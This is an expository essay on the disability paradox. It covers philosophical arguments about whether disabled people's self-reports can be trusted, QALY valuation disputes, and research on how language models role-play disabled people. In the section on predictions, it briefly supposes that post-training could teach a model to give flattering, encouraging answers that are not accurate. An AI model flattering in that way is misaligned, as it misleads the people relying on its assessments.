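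Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, concludes that neither of the usual accounts of adaptive preference supports a blanket claim that disabled people's judgments of their own lives are distorted. That seems right. A critic needs evidence about the particular preference, and one who distrusts disabled people's judgments without it should be equally suspicious of parents who say that having children was the best thing they ever did.

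### Whether it is wrong to cause a disability

Guy Kahane, Julian Savulescu and the philosopher Greg Bognar reject the mere-difference view. Kahane and Savulescu argue, among other things, that if disability were a mere difference, causing a disability should be about as acceptable as removing one. Almost everyone thinks causing one is much worse.

Barnes answers that causing a disability can be wrong for other reasons. Doing so interferes in someone's life without their consent, they might turn out not to like being disabled, and becoming disabled is disruptive even for people who later do well. But most of these reasons seem weaker for a newborn baby, who has no settled way of life to disrupt and whose parents make many choices without her consent. Many people would still think it wrong to give a healthy baby a drug that made her deaf. Barnes suspects they think so because they already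 believe deafness is bad, in which case their reaction is not independent evidence that it is. Kahane and Savulescu think the reaction has independent weight.

Reports from contented deaf adults alone can't resolve this, because someone may agree that the child would be happy and still think the drug would wrong her. It might help to correct people's predictions about life as a deaf person and then ask them about the drug again. If they became much less opposed to it, their opposition must have rested largely on those predictions.

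Barnes's 2009 position is less radical than the phrase "mere difference" suggests. She argues that parents have a duty to vaccinate a child against polio, because polio can seriously harm parts of the child's life even if other parts later make up for it. So people can reasonably want to prevent a disability without believing that disabled people have worse lives overall.

Jeff McMahan argues that if every disability were neutral, a person who had all of them at once should be no worse off than most people, and that nobody can believe this. One possible answer is that people can get much the same good in several ways. A blind person may find as much beauty in music as a sighted person finds in music and painting together. Someone who can neither see nor hear can enjoy neither, so two disabilities together can do great harm even if either alone would do little.

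But this answer implies that a blind music lover has less to fall back on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers who think disabled people can live as well as anyone else also accept that doing so may take them more effort or luck, and that they may be at greater risk of losing what they have. The music lover's satisfaction today may not reflect that risk. So an outsider who wants to keep her own sight partly as insurance isn't necessarily predicting that blind people are unhappy.

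### Goods other than happiness

Dan Moller (2011), in *Wealth, Disability, and Happiness*, argued that happiness is not all that matters in a life. Suppose a botanist loses her sight and within three years is as cheerful as before. She has still lost the ability to see plants, which she had good reason to value. If she would give up a year of life to see them again, her good mood doesn't show that she is mistaken.

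Dan Brock made a similar point about disability in general. He thought serious disabilities could close off valuable activities and limit people's control over their lives, even when they had adapted and were happy. If he was right, satisfaction surveys would miss some of the harm.

Insiders' testimony is relevant to this too, because insiders describe what they do as well as how they feel. In 1990 Connie Panzarino wrote that she was mostly paralyzed, ate only puréed food and needed her assistants to reposition her every 20 minutes. She also ran a therapy practice, made art with her mouth and took her blender to restaurants, where she had it filled with lobster or whatever else she liked. Readers can learn from her account that a person with her disabilities can work, travel and have a sexual relationship, even if they don't trust what she says about her feelings.

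Evidence of this kind seems to have affected philosophical theory. Nussbaum once listed the use of all five senses among the capabilities that a flourishing life requires, which implied that no blind or deaf person could flourish. From about 2000 she changed the requirement to being able to use the senses, because she recognized how well many disabled people live. She corrected her mistake about what was possible without adopting the view that only satisfaction matters.

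### Experiences that people cannot know in advance

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is an imaginary chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it say they love it and would never go back. But you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and your friends may love it only because becoming vampires changed their tastes.

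Losing one's hearing, or gaining it for the first time, might be like this. If so, a hearing person cannot judge deafness by imagining it. She may learn from testimony that she would probably be content, but not whether she should be guided by what she cares about now or by what she would come to care about. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like. This helps little with disability, which few people choose.

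The argument applies equally to insiders. A man deaf from birth who says hearing would add nothing to his life is judging an experience he has never had, just as the hearing woman is when she says deafness would ruin hers. People who become disabled as adults have lived both ways, but their memories and tastes may have changed since. That is one reason the disagreement between current and former colostomy patients is hard to settle.

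Outsiders can still learn how satisfied insiders are. A doctor who has never taken a drug can know that a third of patients feel sick on it. A healthy person can likewise learn from dialysis patients' mood records that their weeks are mostly pleasant, without knowing what it is like to be on dialysis.

### Whether patients or the public should set priorities

Health services face this dispute in practice when they decide how much a year of life with some condition is worth. Elliott and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?*, list Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands and England among the countries whose agencies recommend values from the general public, who imagine health states that interviewers describe. The usual justification is that everyone who pays for health care through taxes should have a say in how it is distributed. Sweden's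 Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers values from people who have the condition, on the grounds that they know what they are valuing. In August 2026, NICE reaffirmed England's choice by deciding to adopt new values from the UK public.

Patients usually give higher values, but using those values would not always help patients. Suppose the public values a year with some condition at 0.6 of a year in full health, and patients value it at 0.9. The table shows the benefit of two treatments in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

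| Whose value | Saving a patient's life for ten years | Curing the condition for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Public (0.6) | 6 | 4 |
| Patients (0.9) | 9 | 1 |

Using the patients' higher value makes saving their lives look more worthwhile and curing them look much less worthwhile. A disability organization might reasonably want the higher value for assessing a ventilator and the lower one for assessing a new drug for the condition itself.

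The choice of value can also change a decision about life and death. Wilkinson and Savulescu (2014), in *Disability, discrimination and death*, discuss babies with the most severe form of spinal muscular atrophy, who may develop a kind of locked-in syndrome and need a ventilator to survive. An older estimate put the cost at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Caregivers had valued life with this disease and similar ones at 0.36 on average, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.11 to 0.65. Taking the lower cost, the price of each QALY is:

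at 0.11: $100,000 ÷ 0.11 ≈ $909,000

at 0.36: $100,000 ÷ 0.36 ≈ $278,000

at 0.65: $100,000 ÷ 0.65 ≈ $154,000

Wilkinson had used the lowest value in an earlier editorial, reasoning that these babies were the most severely affected, and concluded that the treatment could not be justified. A parent then wrote to ask whether using QALYs was discriminatory when the alternative to treatment was death. Wilkinson and Savulescu argue that predicted disability is relevant to rationing, even assuming that treatment would benefit the child.

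Testimony can change the value in this calculation, and perhaps should, since locked-in adults often report a much better quality of life than 0.11 suggests. But even with a value of 1, the cost would still be $100,000 a year. Testimony cannot settle whether a health service should pay that, or whether it should weight years of life by their quality at all. Some critics of QALYs propose giving equal weight to every year of life that treatment adds.

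### Information or opinion

If patients value health states differently from the public only because they know more, there seems to be little reason to prefer the public's values. But patients may also have different opinions about what matters, and then a health service that used their values would be favoring some citizens' preferences over others'. Elliott and Tsuchiya tried to distinguish these explanations. They reasoned that people with serious depression know more than others about depression but not about pain, so if they also value pain differently, the reason must be a difference of opinion.

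Elliott and Tsuchiya reanalyzed a survey of 802 British adults. Each person made ten choices between two lives that differed in length and in five aspects of health, including mobility, pain, and anxiety or depression. They compared 59 people who had severe or extreme anxiety or depression with 130 similar people who did not, and did the same for 53 people with severe or extreme pain.

The anxious or depressed group did not value life with anxiety or depression significantly differently from the comparison group, but they gave lower values to life with pain. Slight pain reduced the value of a year by 0.39 for them and by almost nothing for the comparison group. For extreme pain, the reductions were 0.64 and 0.38. General gloom doesn't explain this, because the same people valued the worst possible health state slightly higher than the comparison group did.

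The result is fragile. Elliott and Tsuchiya made 40 such comparisons and found seven differences at a lenient threshold, where chance alone would produce about four. Two of the seven passed the usual stricter threshold, about as many as chance would produce. Four of the seven were about pain in the anxious or depressed group and went in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than the total, but all four came from the same 59 people. These people also rated slight pain as worse than moderate pain, which suggests that the estimates are noisy. Elliott and Tsuchiya call the evidence exploratory.

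The reasoning behind the test is also open to question. A quarter of the anxious or depressed group had serious pain themselves, compared with 5% of the comparison group, so the anxious or depressed people may well have known more about pain. Elliott and Tsuchiya reply that this should have raised their values for pain, because where serious pain made any difference in the study's data, people who had it valued extreme pain less negatively. The reply is fair, but it conflicts with earlier research in which people in pain valued life with pain lower than others did. Depressed people may also know how much harder pain is to bear when you are already depressed, which would be information that others lack rather than an opinion.

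Even if patients and the public do have different opinions, using the public's values also favors the preferences of one group, a mostly healthy majority. The argument from taxation supports giving taxpayers a say in what matters, but it doesn't justify relying on their mistaken beliefs about life with an illness. One compromise is to tell members of the public what patients report before asking for their values, as the experiment with the arthritis recordings did. Any remaining difference between their values and those of patients would be easier to defend as a difference of opinion.

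The value patients place on their own health also depends on how interviewers put the question. In *Influence of elicitation procedure and phrasing on health state valuations* (2019), diabetes patients in Nanjing valued their own health in a time trade-off. The average was 0.70 when interviewers offered one choice after another, and 0.87 when they asked an open question used for a Swedish set of patients' values. Some patients disliked the suggestion that they might "give up" years of life, and a version without those words produced an average of 0.74.

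### Which beliefs testimony can correct

Insiders can correct outsiders' beliefs about how people with a disability feel and what they do all day. If an outsider predicts that most people with paraplegia are miserable, people with paraplegia are in a good position to say that the prediction is wrong.

Disabled people can speak with much less authority about whether they would have been better off without the disability than about the lives they have, because they have not lived the alternative either. The ratings people give their lives before and after becoming disabled are better evidence. On average those ratings fall, which supports the outsiders' belief, though the drop is usually smaller than outsiders imagine.

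Whether testimony should change an outsider's wish to avoid a disability depends on the reason for the wish. Some of the emergency staff in the spinal injury survey wanted nothing done to keep them alive after a severe injury. If a nurse wants this because she expects to be miserable for the rest of her life, the survivors' reports give her a strong reason to reconsider. Another nurse might want it because she cannot accept depending on other people to wash and dress her. Survivors can tell her that many people come to mind this less than they expected, but she may believe them and still not want to become someone who doesn't mind.

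## What learning from mixed text should lead a model to say

A nurse who hears from survivors of spinal cord injury knows that they have lived with the injury. The text used to train language models rarely comes with a label for whether the writer has the condition described, so a model has to infer this from the text itself.

This inference helps with prediction because people are fairly consistent. As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains, one speaker's traits, values and style persist from document to document, which makes the rest of that speaker's text easier to predict. A post that begins with a complaint about cramps in the third session of the week will probably continue as a dialysis patient would continue it. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, therefore describe a pretrained model as a mixture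 of possible authors. In words, their formula is:

probability of a continuation = the sum, over all possible authors, of (probability of that author, given the text so far) × (probability that this author would write the continuation)

The formula describes an ideal model, with enough training on representative text.

### A mixture of two voices

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that outsiders write 90% of the text about life with some disability and imply a rating of 3 out of 10. Insiders write the other 10% and imply a rating of 7. If a prompt gives no clue to the author, the model's average rating is:

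0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 7 = 3.4

Now suppose the prompt begins "I've used a wheelchair for eleven years", which makes an insider author 95% likely. The average becomes 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 7 = 6.8. The label "a person with a disability" is a much weaker clue, because charities, insurers and newspapers use it too. If it makes an insider author 30% likely, the average is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2.

The correction shares are 0.10, 0.95 and 0.30, equal to the probabilities that the author is an insider. The model's knowledge of disability is the same for every prompt. The shares differ because the wording of the prompt changes how likely the model is to write as an insider.

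An average can also mislead, because no writer in this example would say 3.4. A model that samples from the mixture would usually answer 3 and occasionally 7. Developers can make a model favor its most likely answers by lowering a setting called temperature. At the lowest temperature, the model would always answer 3, so the label would have no effect.

| Prompt | Chance of an insider author | Average rating | Likeliest rating |
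|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 10% | 3.4 | 3 |
| "A person with a disability" | 30% | 4.2 | 3 |
| First-person opening | 95% | 6.8 | 7 |

A cue must be very distinctive to identify an insider when most authors are outsiders. The odds of an insider author start at 1 to 9, and a probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the opening phrase must be 19 × 9 = 171 times as common per page in insiders' text as in outsiders'. The label needs to be only about 4 times as common to raise the probability to 30%. A sentence about eleven years in a wheelchair might be distinctive enough to reach 95%, but novelists who can walk also write such sentences, and they may portray their characters as miserable.

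### Labels and life stories

Research on American political parties shows how much the cue can matter. In the surveys that Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) used for *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Democrats rated Democrats' morality, intelligence and other traits an average of 1.63 points more favorably than Republicans did. The researchers gave pretrained models a party and other personal details and asked for the same ratings. When one model, Mistral-Small, received these details as a short list of questions and answers, it rated Democrats almost identically whether it was answering as a Democrat or as a Republican, with a gap of only 0.05 points.

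When a long first-person life story replaced the list, the gap rose to 1.02, or 62% of the human figure. Longer stories also brought the range of answers closer to people's. Kang and colleagues cite a finding by Wang and colleagues that models given a demographic label tend to answer as outsiders would, which is what we would expect if models learn from a mix of insider and outsider text. But members of both parties write a great deal about themselves, while people with locked-in syndrome write far less, so a model given even a long life story may have little insider text to draw on.

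The form of a label also affects a model's answers. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested five post-trained models on 15 groups defined by race and gender. Names such as "Ms. Hernandez" produced fewer stereotypes and a closer match to survey answers than descriptions such as "a Hispanic woman", and an interview format also helped. The largest model did worse than the smallest. However, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) describes earlier research in which explicit descriptions moved a model further toward a group's views than names did.

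Disability has no equivalent of a surname. The closest thing may be an incidental detail that outsiders rarely think to mention, such as a wheelchair battery dying on the way home.

### Independent errors and shared ones

A model can be right more often than the people whose text it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. At a very low temperature, where it almost always picked the most likely move, it played at a rating of about 1,500. Weak players make different blunders, so the most likely move is often a good one, and choosing it works like a majority vote. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, probably because their games were less varied.

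A vote doesn't help when most of the voters make the same mistake. We can split an outsider's guess into three parts:

guess = right figure + shared error + individual error

If the shared error is −2 points and individual errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of 1,000 guesses has a typical error of √(2² + 1.5² ÷ 1,000), or about 2.0 points. Averaging removes nearly all of the individual error but leaves the shared error unchanged. Outsiders' errors about disability seem to be largely shared, since most of the emergency staff made the same mistake about spinal injury.

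Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the chess research to written facts. They simulated experts who wrote about an invented world, and trained models on the results. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The researchers point out that real non-experts often share their misconceptions. A model can then still do better than its sources if people write more about what they know than about what they don't. With two sources, A and B, a model that reproduces the mixture can beat both only if this product is positive on average across the questions:

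(A's accuracy − B's accuracy) × (A's share of the text − B's share)

In the invented mixture, even if insiders were always right about quality of life and outsiders never were, the product would be (1 − 0) × (0.1 − 0.9) = −0.8, because the better-informed group writes too little. Narrower questions may have a different result, since insiders and their caregivers probably write most of the text about sleeping with a ventilator or traveling with a power chair. A model might therefore describe a disabled person's day accurately and still underestimate how much they enjoy it.

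Training might favor the truth for some other reason, perhaps because true statements fit together better. Krestnikov tested a version of this idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), using text in which every math problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the correct solution. A model with 86 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) put 59% on the correct solution when the errors were random, but 49% when the errors all followed one false rule.

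The belief that disability makes life miserable resembles the false rule, because it leads to a similar answer in every case. But the comparison is loose, because these models were tiny and Krestnikov found that they favored the correct solutions over one consistent error of a different kind, with no clear explanation.

### How a model might learn which sources to rely on

In principle, a model could give insiders' text more weight than its share of the training data. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed how this might happen. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on statements of who each alias was, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers,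 and statements with the other always conflicted with them. They then trained the model on statements about new aliases, using both tags but no answers. When tested on the new aliases, the model was more likely to treat a statement as true if it had the reliable tag.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets this as an inference. If a source's statements keep agreeing with the rest of the text, the source's reliability would explain the agreement. To make this inference, the model must be able to recognize the source and must have other text to compare the source's statements with.

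Insiders write in the first person, often on patient forums, and mention details that few outsiders know. Some of those details also appear elsewhere. For example, a patient's description of how long dialysis takes will agree with hospital leaflets, but the leaflets contain nothing that would confirm that she enjoys her life.

It is unclear whether a patient's accuracy about the schedule would make a model rely on her about the enjoyment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested a similar question in an invented village. It showed six models the records of two people who forecast river levels, one right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. Five of the models gave claims about hidden natural causes, such as the source of a fever, 18 to 30 points more credence out of 100 when the better forecaster endorsed them. For claims about spirits, the difference was never more than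 6 points. A patient's enjoyment fits neither category, so the result could apply either way. The models also saw the forecasters' records directly, whereas in pretraining a patient's record would be scattered across many documents.

A more basic problem is that Krasheninnikov and colleagues count a source as reliable if it helps the model predict other text, whether or not it tells the truth. If outsiders write 90% of the text about paraplegia, a gloomy newspaper column will predict most of the other text better than an insider's cheerful post does. The mechanism that could favor insiders could therefore teach a model to discount them.

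Developers can make sources easier to recognize by adding web addresses to the training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that the addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source, which might let a model treat a patient forum as a distinct source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to match one trained on 100 billion without them, while adding a quality score for each document did not speed up training. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained with such added information were worse at inferring hidden features of a text from a short prompt. This may matter for questions about disability, many of which are short.

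Experiments with sources named in the prompt suggest that insiders start at a disadvantage. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts about invented people and places. The models generally favored governments and newspapers over individuals and social media users, but repeating a claim from a less favored source could reverse the preference. Disabled people mostly write as individuals, and there are enough outsiders to repeat their own claims more often. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that models relied more on documents than on users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and test. A model might therefore give less weight to a disabled user's account of her own life than to an article about people like her.

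But models don't weigh sources very carefully. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, told 13 models what real news sites had supposedly said and measured how far the models changed their answers. A site's reliability made almost no difference, and its popularity had about twice as much influence, which was still weak. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that two models moved toward a prediction even when the prompt described its source as right 0% of the time. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarize a reputable source and ignore a post from Reddit, a discussion site, but the post still influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries by four leading models of the time. The influence of low-ranked sources is bad for accuracy in general, but it might allow some insiders' testimony to affect an answer.

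### Stating the finding without applying it

Training text also includes research on the disability paradox. If a user asks what the paradox is, the model will probably explain it well, because the most likely continuation resembles a psychology textbook. But if the user asks how satisfied a 50-year-old man with paraplegia is likely to be, the most likely continuation may resemble a newspaper story or a clinical note. The model could therefore explain that outsiders underestimate disabled people's satisfaction and still underestimate this man's.

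To apply the finding, a model has to recognize that outsiders underestimate quality of life with paraplegia and that its own first estimate resembles theirs, then conclude that it should raise the estimate. Abreu and colleagues tested a simpler version, where a model had to combine two facts that no single expert knew. It succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which answers were common. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it succeeded more than 60% of the time. A model that reasons in writing before it rates a life may also do better than one that gives only a number.

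Researchers have found gaps between knowledge and action in other fields. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested a small model on medical cases written by doctors. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity scored 98.2% on a standard measure of how well it ranked hazardous cases above harmless ones, but the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls the difference a 53-point gap, which subtracts one kind of measure from another. Still, the model missed more than half of the hazards when the relevant information was present inside it.

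*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) had models compete in a simulated market. GPT-4.1-mini usually described the right strategy in about 30% of cases but carried it out only once in 135. GPT-5-mini did better. Under one set of instructions, it described and carried out the right strategy equally often, but it still sometimes described the strategy without following it.

The gap seems smaller in newer and larger models, at least in medicine. According to *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), the most cautious model worked out an appropriate cancer treatment but failed to commit to it in 9.1% of cases. Some of this caution may be reasonable, since it often occurred when guidelines allowed several treatments.

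*STOCKTAKE* (2026) illustrates how hard the gap is to measure. When supply problems lasted for many weeks, models running a simulated shop often identified the problem and still ran out of stock. But the problem was easiest to identify in the worst weeks, when it was also hardest to fix, so running out of stock doesn't prove that a model failed to act on what it had identified.

The source experiment by Schuster and colleagues is closer to the question of testimony. It tested which of two sources models favored when facts conflicted, and also asked them directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. A model that describes disabled people as the best judges of their own lives may therefore give their reports little weight.

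Reminding a model of its weaknesses might not be enough to help. *MIRROR* (2026) found that telling models where they tended to fail did not reduce their failures. Yet stated facts can change what a model does. Marks and colleagues describe a model whose training text said that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of this. The fact about Pangolin specifies exactly what to do, whereas the disability paradox doesn't specify what number to give for a particular man with paraplegia.

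### Three predictions

Post-training could raise a model's estimates without making them more accurate. A person comparing two descriptions of life with paraplegia may prefer the warmer one without knowing which is right. If developers reward the answers that people prefer, the model may learn to be encouraging about every condition, including depression and chronic pain. Post-training could improve accuracy if the people judging the answers knew the research, but warmth is much easier to judge than accuracy.

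The mixture suggests that a model will give the outsiders' answer by default. If a prompt contains only a diagnosis or a label such as "a person with a disability", the correction share should be much closer to 0 than to 1. A share near 1 would count against this prediction and might mean that insiders' text is more common or more influential than the example assumes, or that the model is applying the research.

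A strong first-person cue should produce the insiders' answer, with a share near 1. To test this fairly, the prompt should describe ordinary life with the condition but not how happy the writer is, because otherwise the model could repeat what the prompt says. Pain is a useful control because outsiders tend to overrate life with it, so a first-person cue should lower the model's rating of life with pain and raise its rating of life with paraplegia.

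The remaining prediction is overshoot, meaning a share above 1. A habit of reassurance or overapplying the disability paradox could cause this. Researchers can separate the effects of post-training from those of the original text by giving a model the same prompts before and after post-training. If only the later version overshoots, post-training is the likely cause.

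## Tests in which language models answer as disabled people

If outsiders write most of the text about disability, a model told only that it is "a person with a disability" should give an answer close to the outsiders'. In the most direct test so far, Bombieri and Rospocher (*Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, 2025) had four language models fill in a survey that ended with a question about life satisfaction.

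### Filling in a survey

Bombieri and Rospocher asked the models to act as a person living in the United States and choose one answer to each of 13 questions. They took the questions from the US Census Bureau, the Pew Research Center and the polling company YouGov, so they knew how real Americans had answered. Some prompts gave no other details about the person, while others added a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, such as "You are a person with a disability". Each model completed the survey 200 times for each prompt, in a new chat each time.

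Two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were commercial. The others were Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, which anyone can download.

When the prompt gave no description, the models kept inventing much the same person, a white American in their early thirties with a degree, a full-time professional job and no disability. In 200 attempts, GPT-4o-mini produced only 10 different sets of answers and Gemma 3 only 7. The invented people also reported higher life satisfaction, averaging between 7.4 (Gemma 3) and 8.06 (OLMo 2) out of 10, compared with 5.96 among YouGov's respondents, and none of them gave a low score.

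The disabled personas gave lower ratings than the generic ones in every model. Bombieri and Rospocher single out Gemma 3, whose disabled personas averaged 4.3.

The study includes neither disabled Americans' own ratings nor other people's predictions of them, so it can't show whether Gemma 3's 4.3 matches the outsiders' answer. The correction share can't be calculated without both figures either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders would predict 3.5. Gemma 3's share would be (4.3 − 3.5) ÷ (5.5 − 3.5) = 0.4 if disabled Americans' actual average were 5.5, but 0.8 if it were 4.5.

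The direction of the change is probably right, since most studies find somewhat lower ratings among disabled people. Whether the change is too large depends on the starting point. Gemma 3's disabled personas rated their lives 3.1 points lower than its generic ones. The largest fall Lucas found when people became disabled was 1.27 standard deviations. A fall of 3.1 points is larger than that unless the standard deviation of people's ratings is at least 2.4 points. The persona prompt also covers mild disabilities, so 3.1 points looks like an exaggeration. But part of the difference arises because the generic personas rated their lives higher than real Americans do. The disabled personas were only 1.7 points below the real American average, which would be much less surprising.

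The disabled personas also had less education and lower earnings than the others, often worked fewer hours, and were the only ones who were ever divorced. A language model writes its answers in order, and each one can influence the next. By the time it reached the satisfaction question, a model might already have described a divorced woman on a low income, and it might have given a low rating for those reasons. To avoid a similar problem in surveys of people, the OECD advises asking about life satisfaction near the start. Real disabled people also tend to have less money, so some of these details are realistic, but the study can't separate the effect of disability from the effects of the other hardships that the models added.

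The models generated a narrow range of disabled personas. Three of them made every disabled persona a woman, although nearly half of disabled Americans are male. According to the Census figures in the paper, 42% of disabled Americans are 65 or older. Only 8% of OLMo 2's disabled personas were that old, and none of the other models' were. The personas therefore almost never included someone like a retired man with a bad hip, who may be quite content.

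Models don't always exaggerate differences between groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models, 22 with openly available weights and 15 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answer workplace questionnaires using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. When the researchers changed only one detail of a profile, the answers moved by about as much as real groups differed. Changing whether the employee was a manager moved them by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real managers and other staff. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44.

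Those profiles already contained other facts about the person, which left the model less to invent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did not vary disability, so we don't know whether a fuller profile would have prevented Gemma 3's large drop.

### Insiders' own words and outsiders' imitations

To tell whether a model answers as disabled people do or as others imagine they would, researchers need answers from both groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected such answers from 3,200 people for *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. The study covered 16 identities, including having ADD or ADHD (disorders of attention) and having impaired vision. For each identity, 100 people with it answered as themselves, and 100 people without it answered as they imagined such a person would.

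In July and August 2023, four models answered the same questions after being told to speak from the perspective of someone with a given identity. One question was what it is like to have that identity in American society. The disability groups also gave their opinions on immigration and climate change. All the answers were in sentences.

Wang and colleagues then measured whether each model's answers were closer to the insiders' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures because there is no single right way to compare texts. Two counted shared words, and two used a program that converts sentences into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences with similar meanings. The last two sorted answers into five categories, such as how difficult the person's life sounded, and compared the results. Before comparing the answers, the researchers removed phrases that named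 the identity, such as "as a blind person", so that these would not affect the comparison.

Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions. When the models answered as a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons and 27 of the 48. Such an answer could look like GPT-4's on immigration, which mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", whereas a real person with poor eyesight would probably have talked about immigration itself.

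The result of 18 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the six measures all scored the same answers. The human groups' answers also often differed little, so the models' answers may be closer to the imitations without being far from the insiders' answers. "Impaired vision" also included color blindness. A color-blind person may have little to report, while a sighted person asked to imagine impaired vision probably thinks of blindness. If the models also wrote about blindness, some of their distance from the insiders came from describing a more severe condition.

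Wang and colleagues do not list ADHD among the identities for which most comparisons favored the imitations. They suspect that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than insiders do. White people, for example, seldom bring up their own race, and answers written as a white person were closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons about life in America. Answers written as a person with ADHD may have avoided the problem because so many people with ADHD write about the condition online. This would fit the mixture example, in which the answer depends on who writes most of the text containing the label.

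An answer can sound like an outsider's without being too gloomy. A sighted person, for example, may imitate a blind person badly and still guess correctly how satisfied blind people are. The researchers did find excessive gloom on race, where outsiders made life in America sound harder than insiders did, and the models made it sound harder still. That would be a correction share below 0, but part of the difference may come from the scoring, since people rated their own answers and GPT-3.5 rated the models'.

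Replacing a label with a name helped somewhat. Answers written as "Darnell Pierre" were often closer to Black men's own answers than those written as "a Black man", but still did not fully match them. The researchers tested names only for combinations of race and gender. Raising the temperature setting to get more varied answers did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 began writing nonsense before its answers were as varied as people's.

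These results are more than three years old, and two of the models were small even in 2023. Wang and colleagues argued that the problem would be hard to fix in newer models, because most training text doesn't identify its author. Lutz and colleagues' comparison of names and labels supports this for race and gender in newer models.

### Posts written as disabled people

Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, found what looks like the opposite problem. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B to write social media posts as a person with a disability or, more specifically, as a person with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. Each post had to introduce its author and do one other thing, such as share the day's emotions or ask the community a question. Each model wrote 10 posts for each of the 36 combinations of person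 and activity, 360 in all, and another 360 simply as "a person".

For comparison, the researchers collected 1,250 posts from six Reddit forums, one for disability in general and one for each of the five conditions. They used Mixtral to find posts in which people wrote about their own disability, and three people then checked the selection.

When the models wrote posts as disabled people, a program that scores the emotional tone of words rated 96.4% of Gemini's posts and 99.7% of GPT-4o-mini's as positive. It rated 53.1% of the Reddit posts as negative. A second program, which checked for signs of depression, found severe signs in 20.4% of the Reddit posts and moderate signs in another 26.3%. It found no signs in GPT-4o-mini's posts, and moderate signs in one of Mixtral's and about 15 (4.2%) of Gemini's.

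The topics also differed. Words such as "community", "inclusion" and "journey" were much more common in the models' posts, while Reddit users wrote more about jobs, pain, school and doctors. In many of the models' posts, a difficulty led to personal growth and then to acceptance. The blind person GPT-4o-mini portrayed was proud, passionate about accessibility and inspired by friends. An autistic Reddit user described feeling close to a meltdown all the time and not wanting to talk to anyone.

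Bombieri and colleagues conclude that the models idealize disability. They connect this to "inspiration porn", a critical term for portrayals that use disabled people mainly to inspire everyone else.

### Whether support forums are a fair comparison

The conclusion depends on whether Reddit posts show how disabled people usually feel, and they probably don't. People often post because they need something, and "advice" and "vent" were among the words more common on Reddit. A man who lives contentedly with cerebral palsy may have no reason to post about it. Bombieri and colleagues point out that the forums are meant for sharing experiences and making friends, not specifically for complaints. But if these posts were typical, nearly half of disabled people would be writing in ways that suggest depression. That is hard to reconcile with surveys in which most insiders report a good quality of life,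 though the surveys also have selection problems.

The depression forum doesn't explain most of the signs of depression the program found. The forum supplied 204 of the 1,250 posts. Even if the program found signs in all 204, it must also have found them in about 380 of the other 1,046, or 36%.

The instructions may matter more. The models were asked to introduce themselves to strangers, while most of the Reddit users probably weren't introducing themselves. A disabled woman joining a new website may mention her dog and her favorite band but not bring up her unpaid bills until a later post. The fairest comparison would be with disabled people given the same instructions as the models.

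Posts by nondisabled people on similar forums would also help for comparison, because those on a forum for new parents or people looking for work might be just as gloomy. Bombieri and colleagues say they have no such posts because people rarely announce that they are not disabled.

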